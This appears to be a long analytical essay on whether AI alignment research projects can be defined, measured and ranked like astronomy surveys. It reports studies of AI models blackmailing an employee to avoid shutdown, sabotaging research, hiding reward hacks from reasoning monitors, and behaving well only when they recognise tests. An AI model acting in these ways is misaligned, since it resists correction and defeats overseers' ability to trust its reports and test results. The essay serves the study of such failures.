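Suppose a new training method makes AI agents follow their operators' intentions much more reliably on long tasks, whoever the operators are. This would be close to an ideal alignment project under Christiano's definition. It would be incomplete under Gabriel's definition, because the agents would also need limits on which intentions they carry out. If the aim is to reduce harm, the method's value depends on what the operators do with their more obedient agents.

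Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, explain how such a method could make things worse. If a future AI that far exceeds human abilities has goals its designers didn't intend, it may seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and it may eventually take control from humanity. But if the AI reliably serves its operators, they gain enormous power and could use it to dominate everyone else. They could not do this with an AI that ignored orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

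Invented figures can illustrate how much the definition can matter. Suppose the method lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 4 to 2 per cent but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3 to 6 per cent. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk rises from 7 to 8 per cent. Someone who wants AI to follow people's intentions would call the project a success, while someone who wants to reduce harm would rather it were not funded. If misuse rose only to 4 per cent, the total risk would fall to 6 per cent and both would support the project.

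This conflict is avoidable in principle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some approaches to alignment need not increase misuse, and that only empirical work can show how large the trade-off is for a particular technique. Many projects, such as developing a reliable way to detect when a model is lying to its operator, also look good under all three definitions. Researchers who define the aim differently could therefore produce similar rankings, unless they were ranking many projects like the training method.

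### What the contributors agreed on in Singapore

The best evidence that researchers do agree comes from the two editions of the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first meeting in April 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, government institutes and Chinese universities. According to the Singapore Conference on AI, a committee of eight scientists based a draft on more than a dozen earlier sets of research priorities and on the International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments backed. Participants then commented on the draft in writing and in person over several rounds.

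The result grouped technical research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how likely and how severe harms are. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it, and check that it meets the specification. Control covers how to monitor a system after its release and intervene when necessary.

A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that July. It again had more than 100 contributors, this time from 13 countries, and people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei worked on it alongside people from the American companies. The drafters made societal resilience, previously a part of control, into a fourth area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They also called three priorities critical in light of the past year:

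- preventing and withstanding misuse, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery
- making open-weight models safer (anyone can download and modify these models, and the drafters put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones)
- finding evaluations, alignment methods and control methods that still work on systems that resist oversight, for example by recognising when they are being tested

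Employees of rival companies from rival countries contributed to the same list, which covers both present harms and a possible loss of control over future systems.

However, they did not have to agree on what alignment is. Both editions acknowledge that some of the definitions in use are incompatible. The drafters adopted a working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any. In 2025 they added that they did not claim their definitions were better than others. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes disagreement about how AI should behave as fundamentally unsolvable and recommends research on fair ways to handle it, such as processes modelled on voting. Christiano and Gabriel could both accept that recommendation without agreeing on what an aligned system would do.

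### Including a priority is not ordering it

Contributors who include two priorities agree that both deserve research, but to rank them they would have to say which should get the money when there isn't enough for both. The organisers in Singapore had hoped for an agreed list and a ranking. Officials at the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the 2025 edition was "not merely a list of ideas" and that it offered governments a research roadmap.

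Yet the 2026 edition ranks only a small part of what it includes. The three critical priorities have no ranks, weights or costs, and together they draw on all four research areas. A guide for policymakers lists the most urgent research under seven headings, from cyber misuse to loss of control, with 35 entries in total, some of which overlap. The drafters did not rank the headings or the entries. In their conclusion, they report a high level of agreement on priorities but add that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research objectives.

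The drafters did choose to exclude policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The 2025 edition also had separate sections on metrology (the science of measurement) and on making precise edits to a model, which the 2026 edition lacks. But the drafters did not say that these subjects had become less important, so a funder can't take the change as advice to spend less on them.

Disputed methods show why it is easier to include research areas than to rank them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists scalable oversight as a research area, but warns that it isn't uniquely useful for safety and could increase risk if developers use it to build systems that people cannot monitor. It also includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, with the caveat that its practical value is unclear. Supporters and sceptics can both accept these entries. To rank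 scalable oversight against, say, better filters for training data, they would have to decide how much the warning matters.

Contributors gave up very little to agree. The 2026 Singapore Consensus states that they took part as individuals and did not necessarily express their employers' views. The drafters had no fixed budget to divide, so adding one topic took no money from another, and they called for more investment overall. They present the ease of agreeing as an advantage because it lets competitors cooperate, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share safety information. But it also makes the agreement weaker evidence about priorities than astronomers' support for a decadal survey, which they give knowing that their own telescope may not be built.

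Still, the agreement means something. Contributors who think loss of control is implausible could have objected to listing it with harms that people already suffer, and those who think it likely could have objected to listing it with sexual abuse imagery. Some may have done so, since the published account describes rounds of comments, not a vote. We can conclude that the contributors share a broad aim of preventing serious harm from AI, but not that they would divide a budget similarly.

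### Does a ranking need a single goal?

Astronomers can rank telescopes without sharing a goal because they are willing to compromise. For example, an astronomer might back a cheaper telescope that mainly serves someone else's question and wait for their own turn. So for alignment, a better test than whether researchers share a goal is whether they would give up some progress towards one goal for enough progress towards another, even if they disagree about how much is enough.

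Trading is harder in alignment for at least two reasons. First, a telescope for black holes may use money that planet hunters wanted, but it doesn't make planets harder to find. The training method described earlier, however, could reduce the danger of a takeover while directly increasing the danger of misuse. Second, astronomers who lose in one survey can try again ten years later, but a researcher who expects a catastrophe before then has little reason to wait for another turn.

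It is hard to tell whether researchers who work on present misuse share a goal with those who work on future loss of control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000 per cent between 2024 and 2025. It also judges that current systems are not capable enough to escape human control, though evidence of the relevant abilities is growing. The 2025 edition reports that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control within several years, with some calling it implausible and others likely. This disagreement is about the danger, so a test of whether researchers share a goal has to compare people who agree on how likely loss of control is.

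One way to compare researchers' goals is to state the effects of each project and ask which they would fund. Suppose a grant could either save 8,000 lives by preventing AI-enabled attacks or lower the probability of a loss of control that would kill everyone. Each researcher says how large the reduction in probability would have to be before they chose the second project. With about 8 billion people alive, a reduction of one in a million also saves 8,000 lives on average, so someone who counts only expected deaths among living people would switch at that point. Someone who also cares about future generations would switch at a smaller reduction, and someone who gives more weight to victims of present attacks would need a larger one. A committee could take the median of these answers or bargain over them. But it has nothing to offer a researcher who would never switch, whatever the numbers.

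People who prioritize either present harms or remote risks could refuse to trade one against the other. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist being weighed against the general good, and someone might hold that children's right to protection from abuse outweighs any reduction in a remote risk. Others consider human extinction so bad that no present harm compares with it.

A funder can also rule out the trade in advance. In his call for proposals, *AI alignment topics*, Christiano defined alignment more broadly than he had before, as building AI that robustly advances human interests. But he directed the money at existential risk, by which he meant the risk of AI having irreversible, unintended effects on society's future "rather than causing short-term problems". This choice narrowed the field much more than his definition did. He may not always refuse the trade, since a donor may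 specialise because others already pay for work on present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose drawing such lines across the whole field and want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. That commits them to comparing efforts, but people who agree to compare may still disagree about how much each harm counts.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls both kinds of work critical, so its contributors never had to choose between them. In practice, the choice may be easier in some cases. For sexual abuse imagery, the Consensus describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that are too easy to remove. Someone who cares more about this abuse than about loss of control could therefore support a research grant for work on loss of control while pressing companies to adopt the protections that already exist. Considering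 cost and readiness helps astronomers in the same way. It helps less with cyberattacks, where the Consensus calls for substantial new research on both evaluation and defence.

Funders could avoid the hardest comparisons by dividing their budget between misuse research and loss-of-control research, then asking for a separate ranking of each. They would be deciding how much each goal is worth before the ranking began, much as the sponsors of a decadal survey settle its terms before the committee meets. But the method for making agents follow their operators' intentions could still rank near the top of the loss-of-control list while making misuse worse.

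## Can researchers agree when an alignment project has succeeded?

Two researchers who want the same thing from AI can still disagree about whether a project has brought it closer. Astronomers rarely have this problem with telescopes, because they can specify how sharp the images must be without knowing what the telescope will discover. They can then recognize a failure even if earlier tests missed it. The manufacturer of the Hubble Space Telescope polished its main mirror to slightly the wrong shape and didn't notice because a testing device had been misassembled. But after the telescope was launched in 1990, its pictures of stars came out blurred, and nobody could dispute that it fell short of the requirement.

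An equivalent requirement for an alignment method might be that a future system, far more capable than today's, will not deceive the people who run it. Nobody can check that yet, because the system doesn't exist. Researchers can test the method on current models, but then they have to argue that the result will hold for the future system. If it doesn't, the first clear evidence might be an irreversible disaster.

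### Three levels of success

Suppose a team builds a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags its lies. The project could succeed at three levels:

- Technical success: the method does what its authors say. The detector flags 95 per cent of the lies in a set of recorded conversations, and other teams get the same result.
- Behavioural success: the method improves a measured behaviour. A company uses the detector in training, and its model then lies less often in tests.
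- Risk reduction: the method makes serious harm less likely. Because of the detector, an AI system is less likely to deceive its operators about something that could lead to a catastrophe.

A project can succeed at one level and fail at another. If the company trains its model not to set off the detector, the model may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Its score would then improve while the danger grew. If the detector instead shows that a model lies constantly and the company decides not to release it, the risk falls even though the model behaves no better.

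Researchers can agree most easily on technical success, because another team can rerun the experiment. They can usually agree on a model's score in a behavioural test too, but not always on whether the score reflects how the model behaves elsewhere. It is even harder to agree on whether a project has reduced risk. Nobody has seen the kind of catastrophe that many projects aim to prevent, so researchers cannot compare how often it happens with and without a project's method. They have to estimate the method's effect using threat models, which differ between researchers.

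In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Someone with this view can accept every favourable test of today's models and still think that the hardest part of the problem lies ahead.

### Safety benchmarks that tracked capability

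An early worry about behavioural tests was that many of them partly measured general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined language models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with the same models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores were strongly correlated with capability. If the correlation is 0.9, for example, capability statistically accounts for 81 per cent (0.9²) of the variation in safety scores between models. A team that reported progress on such a benchmark might be taking credit for an improvement that a larger model would have brought anyway.

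Researchers have found ways to separate gains in safety from gains in capability. MASK, a deception benchmark that Ren and others released in 2025, compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with the beliefs it expresses without that pressure, so a model can't score better just by knowing more facts. Researchers can also compare one model before and after training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten kinds of failure, looking for training methods that improved safety scores while largely preserving general capability.

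A better score is more informative once researchers have ruled out capability as the explanation, but the model may still not behave better outside the test.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied tests on which Anthropic's Claude models had done badly. In one fictional scenario, a company plans to shut down an AI that has read emails showing that the employee responsible is having an affair. The AI can blackmail him to stop the shutdown. Other scenarios give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

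The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations. To their surprise, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1 per cent when they nearly tripled the amount of this data.

The project almost completely succeeded by the standard of the test. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of failures. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

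They then tried data that looked much less like the test: conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This gave the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of about 85 million. The model also did better in an audit. Anyone who looked only at the test scores would have judged the two methods equally successful.

A similar difference appeared in Anthropic's products. The company had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained that way. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

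The audits set a stricter criterion than the original test and let researchers agree that one method was better. But Anthropic wrote the audits and ran them on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing cannot rule out that Claude would choose a catastrophic action in some situations, and that they lack systematic evidence about how their methods will work as models grow. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

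Separate audits also lose value if researchers keep using them to choose between methods. Suppose a team tries 20 methods that don't work, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing an audit by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To find out whether the method it chose works, the team would need an audit that it hadn't used to make the choice.

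### Penalising what a model writes

In one training run at Google, the measure improved while the behaviour got worse. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61 per cent, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who monitored only the model's words would have thought the penalty was working.

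If the number of hacks also grew by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 went unmentioned, compared with about 46 of the 126, so the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable Google run, where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The main run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google's researchers could see the problem because they had examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

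Written reasoning may become a worse measure even if developers avoid this mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A project to catch misbehaviour by reading models' reasoning could therefore meet its success criterion on one generation of models and fail on the next. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team wants to monitor models' internal activity directly.

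### When a model recognises the test

The rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent in Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, use this as an example of why a good score can be hard to interpret. The model might have become better behaved, or it might have recognised that the scenarios were tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. That may not be the true rate either, since the alteration could have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. But the original 0 per cent was not enough to show that the model would behave well in real use.

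A model can appear to improve by recognising more tests, even if its behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 10 per cent × (1 − *r*). That rate would be 8 per cent if it recognised 20 per cent of the tests, and 1 per cent if it recognised 90 per cent.

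This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the model may treat an implausible scenario as an exercise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also covers more worrying cases, in which a model that detects a test understates its dangerous capabilities or conceals its misalignment. Artificial scenarios can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude sometimes read their scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

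Further testing is also less likely to settle a disagreement when a model can recognise tests. Suppose training has either given a model good aims or taught it only to behave well in tests it recognises. An optimist puts the chance that it has good aims at 50 per cent, and a sceptic puts it at 10 per cent. They then run a new audit, which a model with good aims would pass 90 per cent of the time and a model without them would pass 30 per cent of the time.

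If a model with good aims passes an audit 90 per cent of the time and a badly aligned one passes 30 per cent of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass triples the odds that the model has good aims. An optimist's estimate rises from 50 to 75 per cent and a sceptic's from 10 to 25 per cent, and further independent audits would bring them closer together. But if the badly aligned model recognises the audit and also passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds, and the optimist and the sceptic could disagree as much after a hundred passes as they did at the start.

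### Criteria that researchers can check

Some projects have success criteria that people with different threat models can accept. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a goal the company set in February 2026 for testing its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already paid outsiders who found ways around its safeguards. By January 2027, it wanted to have an internal method that at least matched their combined ability. It built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' work on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met in October.

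Anthropic chose the comparison and the deadline before it had the result, much as an astronomer specifies the sharpness of an image in advance. The criterion still left room for judgement, because the company had to assess whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It also concerned attacks by outsiders, not the model's aims. Cheng pointed out in November that the roadmap had no goal for alignment. Anthropic may have had several reasons for omitting one, but a comparable criterion for alignment would be harder to write.

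Researchers can agree on success more easily when a project aims to prove a theorem. If a team proves that a certain kind of program can never send data out of a closed system, a computer can check every step of the proof, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about AI risk. Researchers who agree that the project was a complete technical success may still disagree about how much it reduced risk, because some may doubt that a real system satisfies the theorem's assumptions or that leaking data is the most important danger.

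For familiar failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), public benchmarks provide criteria that are weaker than a proof but closer to actual behaviour. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that search the literature, propose training methods and test them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They measured a method's success by how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score it closed. For example, raising a score from 60 to 80 per cent closes half the gap.

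The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not optimised for, in audits that used longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. These results are better evidence than a high score on the training benchmark alone, and they show that behavioural improvements can carry over. They don't show that the improvements would carry over to a model that recognises the audits or is much more capable.

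Anthropic's summary of this work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" but notes that researchers have tools to quantify common failures. One clear case is enough to show that a model can blackmail someone, but a thousand tests without blackmail don't show that it never will. Researchers should therefore find it easier to agree that a method has failed than that it has succeeded. So a funder could ask applicants to name in advance the results that would count against their method.

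Better measurement may also help resolve disputes about causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Its authors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, so researchers at several institutions consider the approach worth trying. But the paper came out in December 2026, too recently to tell whether it will settle any disputes.

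### Would a ranking favour measurable work?

A committee that has to defend its choices has a reason to prefer projects whose success it can demonstrate. Suppose two proposals cost the same. The first would strengthen a safeguard against a known attack. It has an 80 per cent chance of meeting its criterion, and success would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The second is basic research on supervising systems more capable than people. It has a 10 per cent chance of working, but success would lower the probability by 2 percentage points.

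On average, the safeguard project would lower the probability by 0.08 points and the basic research by 0.2 points. A committee that cared only about expected risk reduction would choose the basic research, but one that wanted a likely, visible success would choose the safeguard. However, nobody can be confident in the figures for basic research. If its chance of working is 2 per cent instead of 10, its expected benefit falls to 0.04 points and the safeguard is the better choice on both grounds. Members could check the safeguard team's estimate against earlier work on similar attacks. They would have little to check the basic research estimate against, so they may give it too little weight or argue about it until they run out of time.

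Researchers have been moving towards measurable work even without a ranking. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would try to solve safety problems directly and measure progress by experiment, instead of trying to reverse-engineer how models work. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described this as work on testable proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems and can be studied in today's models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has similarly shifted from trying to understand models fully towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

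These decisions do not prove that the field is biased against work it cannot measure. Lindsey explains the change on practical grounds, saying that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that companies need to find out why. Researchers who get regular feedback are also less likely to spend years on a mistaken idea. But a proxy task is useful only while progress on it reflects progress on the real problem, and a team can fail to notice when that stops being true.

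A committee could limit the bias by asking whether each project's criterion tests technical success, behavioural success or risk reduction. Then it would not treat a precise benchmark result as stronger evidence of lower risk just because the result is precise. The committee could also fund better tests. Experts agree more about this area than about most alignment work.

Automation makes it harder to choose between measurable and unmeasurable work. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best methods developed by automated researchers beat theirs. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve the results. Eight hours is short for a research project, so people might do better with more time. But if AI agents can do benchmark work cheaply, that work will rank well by results per dollar,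 even though it needs fewer human researchers.

Funders might then do more good by paying people to work on problems that lack a clear benchmark, such as scalable oversight. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated research is more dangerous on such problems, because the people checking it may not notice mistakes in it.

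## Can alignment projects be compared with one another?

A committee that knows what it wants and how it will recognise success still has to decide what to rank. Each item needs a clear duration, as well as the clear boundary, cost and result that a space mission has. Alignment researchers mostly argue about agendas, such as interpretability, which have these features only in part.

### A mission and an agenda

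| | Space mission | Alignment agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One spacecraft and its instruments | A shared method and a view of what it could achieve, with no fixed membership |
| Cost | Development, construction, launch and operation | Mostly salaries and computing, which teams may share with product development |
| Duration | A launch date and a planned working life | Open-ended |
| Result | Specified measurements | Papers, tools and ideas, often useful only after further work |

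The cost of a research agenda is hard to separate from other spending. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field from Arb Research, sorts a year's publications into agendas. One is iterative alignment, in which developers adjust a model by optimising its outputs. The review counts more than 500 full-time people working on it "in some sense", because it includes the teams at most AI companies that finish training the models. Those teams also make the models more useful to customers. Teaching a model to stop inventing facts, for example, improves both the product and its alignment, so nobody can say how much of the teams' pay was spent on alignment.

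A single grant is much more like a mission. If a funder pays three people for two years to build a lie detector, the project has a budget, an end date and a promised product. Alignment does have discrete projects, then, but they are far smaller than the agendas people argue about. The 105 areas in the 2025 expert survey fall between the two in size.

### Ordering things without a common unit

Even projects with clear boundaries can seem too different to rank. For example, no unit measures both a proof that a program cannot leak data and a test of whether models lie. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no scale with units, such as metres or dollars, can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if neither is better than the other, they are not equally good,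 and no other comparative relation holds between them. Chang argues that only incomparability rules out a justified choice.

Things with no common unit can sometimes still be compared. Justice and mercy have no common unit, but a policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) describes two ways to compare things without an exact unit. People can rank them in order, or they can use a rough range instead of a precise number. Chang cites Derek Parfit's suggestion that we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian. Similarly, a committee could compare two lie detectors quite precisely, but a lie detector and a theorem only roughly.

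Every comparison also needs what Chang calls a covering consideration, the respect in which one thing is better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of two careers that may be impossible to compare by the sense of purpose they would bring but easy to compare by financial stability. A committee therefore has to say what it is ranking projects by, such as their contribution to science or the harm they would prevent.

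Sometimes two items cannot be compared because the standard does not apply to one of them. The number four is neither tasty nor tasteless, so it makes no sense to ask whether it tastes better than an egg. This problem rarely arises with alignment projects. A project to reduce bias in lending may do almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover, but that means it does badly by that standard, and the committee can still compare it with other projects.

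Chang's work also helps with the worry that agendas embody different values. Understanding AI systems and containing them may be incomparable in the abstract, but particular projects of each kind could still be comparable. For example, a well-designed test of a containment method could clearly be a better use of money than a careless interpretability study.

Some pairs of projects still could not be strictly ordered. Suppose a committee thinks neither a lie detector nor a theory project is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, a 1 per cent cut in the detector's price would make it the better choice. If members still would not prefer it, the two were not equal. Chang thinks such things may be "on a par", a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal, while the philosopher John Broome argues that apparent cases of incomparability are really cases of vagueness. On either view,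 the theory project has no single place on the list, because the committee can rank the cheaper detector above the more expensive one but cannot put the theory project above, below or level with either. The committee could put all three in the same band, which would give a funder less information but still separate them from much worse projects.

### How the division changes the list

An agenda's rank can depend on how finely the organisers divide it. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 agendas under interpretability, with 202 publications in total, and 12 under evaluations, with 183. If we rank by number of publications and treat each field as one agenda, interpretability comes above evaluations.

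If we compare individual agendas instead, red-teaming, an evaluations agenda in which researchers attack models to see what goes wrong, has the most publications, with 57. The largest interpretability agenda is sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, with 44. If the reviewers had merged it with the related agenda of reverse engineering, which has 33, interpretability would lead again with 77.

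A division by purpose would give yet another order. Six agendas aim to catch models that mislead people or hide what they know or can do:

- lie detectors
- methods for extracting what a model knows but does not reveal
- monitoring of written reasoning
- tests for deception
- tests for scheming
- tests for deliberate underperformance

Together, the six have 66 publications, more than red-teaming, if no publication appears twice. Readers could miss this because the review spreads the six over three parts.

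Publication counts measure activity rather than value, and these counts are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and one organisation complained that the titles of its publications were wrong. The reviewers also admit that their interpretability section "isn't very conceptually clean". The example shows only that the order can change while the research stays the same.

The same effect can occur in surveys of experts. Suppose 100 researchers each name the most important area, and 40 choose interpretability, 35 evaluations and 25 control. If the organisers split interpretability into two equally popular parts, each part gets 20 votes, and interpretability goes from first place to two entries tied for last.

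Scoring each area separately avoids this problem, but the ranking then depends on how the areas are divided. Suppose experts would give 4.5 out of 5 to interpretability for monitoring models, 2.5 to full reverse engineering, and 4 to control. If interpretability as a whole gets the average, 3.5, it ranks below control. If it is split in two, its parts rank first and last. Experts asked to score "interpretability" may also not average the parts. One may be thinking of lie detectors and another of a complete account of how a model works, so they would be scoring different things.

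An agenda's supporters therefore have a reason to lobby over how the organisers divide the field. The organisers could limit this by defining each item as what one team could do with, say, $1 million in two years. They could also repeat the ranking with related items merged and split, and tell funders only about the results that don't depend on the grouping. Astronomers face less of this difficulty because they can't easily split a telescope into smaller projects that are useful on their own.

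### Projects that depend on one another

Space missions can depend on each other. The National Academies' *The Decadal Survey Process* (2015), a chapter of the review of past surveys, gives several cases. Astro2010 judged that a telescope for surveying the sky and a giant telescope would each greatly enhance the other. The 2011 planetary survey considered a Mars rover that would collect samples but could succeed only if two more missions in later decades completed the campaign.

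Some alignment projects likewise depend on others. Suppose one team is building a lie detector and another is creating models known to lie, which are needed to test the detector. The first team has a 50 per cent chance of success and the second has a 40 per cent chance. If these chances are independent and each product is useless without the other, funding only one team achieves nothing, while funding both gives a 20 per cent chance of a usable detector. A committee that scored the projects separately might reject both.

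Other projects do partly the same job. If two safeguards would each stop 60 per cent of an AI system's sabotage attempts and they fail independently, together they would stop 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²), so the second adds 24 percentage points. If both miss the same attempts, the second adds nothing. The second safeguard's rank therefore depends on whether the first has funding and on how much their failures overlap. Researchers may not know the overlap until they have built both.

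A committee could in principle compare whole packages instead of single projects, but ten projects make 1,024 possible packages (2¹⁰, including the one that funds nothing), too many to assess carefully. Astronomers and their colleagues rely on discussion instead. In the 2007 Earth science survey, the committee met with its panels after their first round of ranking to look for combinations. It wanted a programme that would still work if an agency dropped or delayed a few missions, and it considered the range of observations more important than any one of them. Dependence between projects makes alignment research harder to rank, but Earth scientists have produced a programme under similar conditions.

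### Small missions and funding lines

Most alignment projects are so small that an astronomy survey would not rank them. According to the National Academies, surveys generally do not define or study the cheaper missions that teams compete to lead. Surveys set scientific goals that these missions should serve, but leave the designs to the teams and agencies, partly so that engineers can use new ideas.

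The British Alignment Project's 60 grants average £450,000, and even NASA's cheaper missions cost many times that. In 2015, NASA's small astrophysics missions could cost up to $120 million, its Venture missions in Earth science up to $150 million, its Explorer missions in solar physics up to $300 million, and Discovery, a line of smaller planetary missions, up to $500 million. The least expensive solar physics Explorers cost about $50 million.

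Alignment has a much smaller budget, so it is fairer to compare projects by the share of available money they would take. A Discovery mission at its cost limit would have taken a third of the $1.5 billion that NASA's planetary division had for one year before the 2011 cut. Even so, surveys did not define such missions. A third of the Alignment Project's £27 million is £9 million, or twenty average grants. The comparison is crude because agencies spread a mission's cost over several years and the £27 million is not an annual budget. But it suggests that a funder of this size would learn little from ranking individual grants.

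Surveys deal with small missions by recommending a funding line, a continuing budget for which teams compete. The 2013 solar physics survey gave this approach unusual prominence. It recommended that NASA first complete the missions already under way, then spend modestly on a collection of research activities, and then hold more frequent competitions for Explorer missions. It ranked these competitions without knowing which missions would win.

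An alignment committee could similarly recommend £10 million a year for research on supervising more capable systems and £5 million for tests of deception, then let reviewers choose among the applications. Its members would have to agree on the size of each budget line, but not on hundreds of individual projects. They would still have to decide which research belongs in each line. A lie detector for AI models, for example, could qualify for funding under interpretability, evaluations or control, and its designers would apply wherever there was least competition.

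A few alignment projects could be big enough to rank one by one. The best candidates are shared facilities, such as a computing cluster for researchers outside the large companies, or a secure site where they could examine but not copy a company's most capable model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes secure evaluation infrastructure among its research areas. A facility has a price, an opening date and a capacity. Like the Hubble telescope, it could also serve people who disagree about what to study. But a ranking of facilities would be little help in judging research that needs only a few people and ordinary computers, including much of the theory.

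### Could alignment have reference missions?

To compare large projects, a committee needs some idea of what each would involve. The solar physics survey's instructions ruled out specific mission designs, and the committee had difficulty estimating the cost of scientific objectives alone. So it developed rough concepts. Engineers spent five weeks on preliminary designs for 12 missions, and six of these went on to independent cost evaluation.

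The National Academies recommend reference missions, which go beyond stating a goal by showing that it is achievable, but leave the design open. Surveys should make clear when they want a particular design. In the 2011 planetary survey, the candidates for NASA's medium-sized New Frontiers line were reference missions, but the Jupiter Europa Orbiter was a specific proposal.

Some alignment projects could have an equivalent. Suppose the goal is to learn whether lie detectors work on models that have learned to evade them. A suitable measurement would be how often outside teams find aims that someone has secretly planted in a model. That requires perhaps 30 test models and a host who keeps the answers secret. If the project needs eight people for two years at $300,000 each per year, plus $1.2 million of computing, it costs $6 million. These figures are invented, but experienced researchers could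 produce better ones in a few weeks, as the engineers did for solar physics. A funder could then compare the project with a computing cluster, and another team could propose a cheaper test.

The same approach would not work for an agenda whose central method nobody has found. A committee can estimate the cost of five years' research on supervising systems far more capable than people, but it cannot offer a design showing that the research would succeed. Anyone who could write that design would already have solved most of the problem. Space scientists face a milder version of this problem when a mission needs an instrument that nobody has built. Surveys may defer even high-priority science until the technology is ready. Doing the same in alignment could postpone work on supervising more capable systems until companies had already built them.

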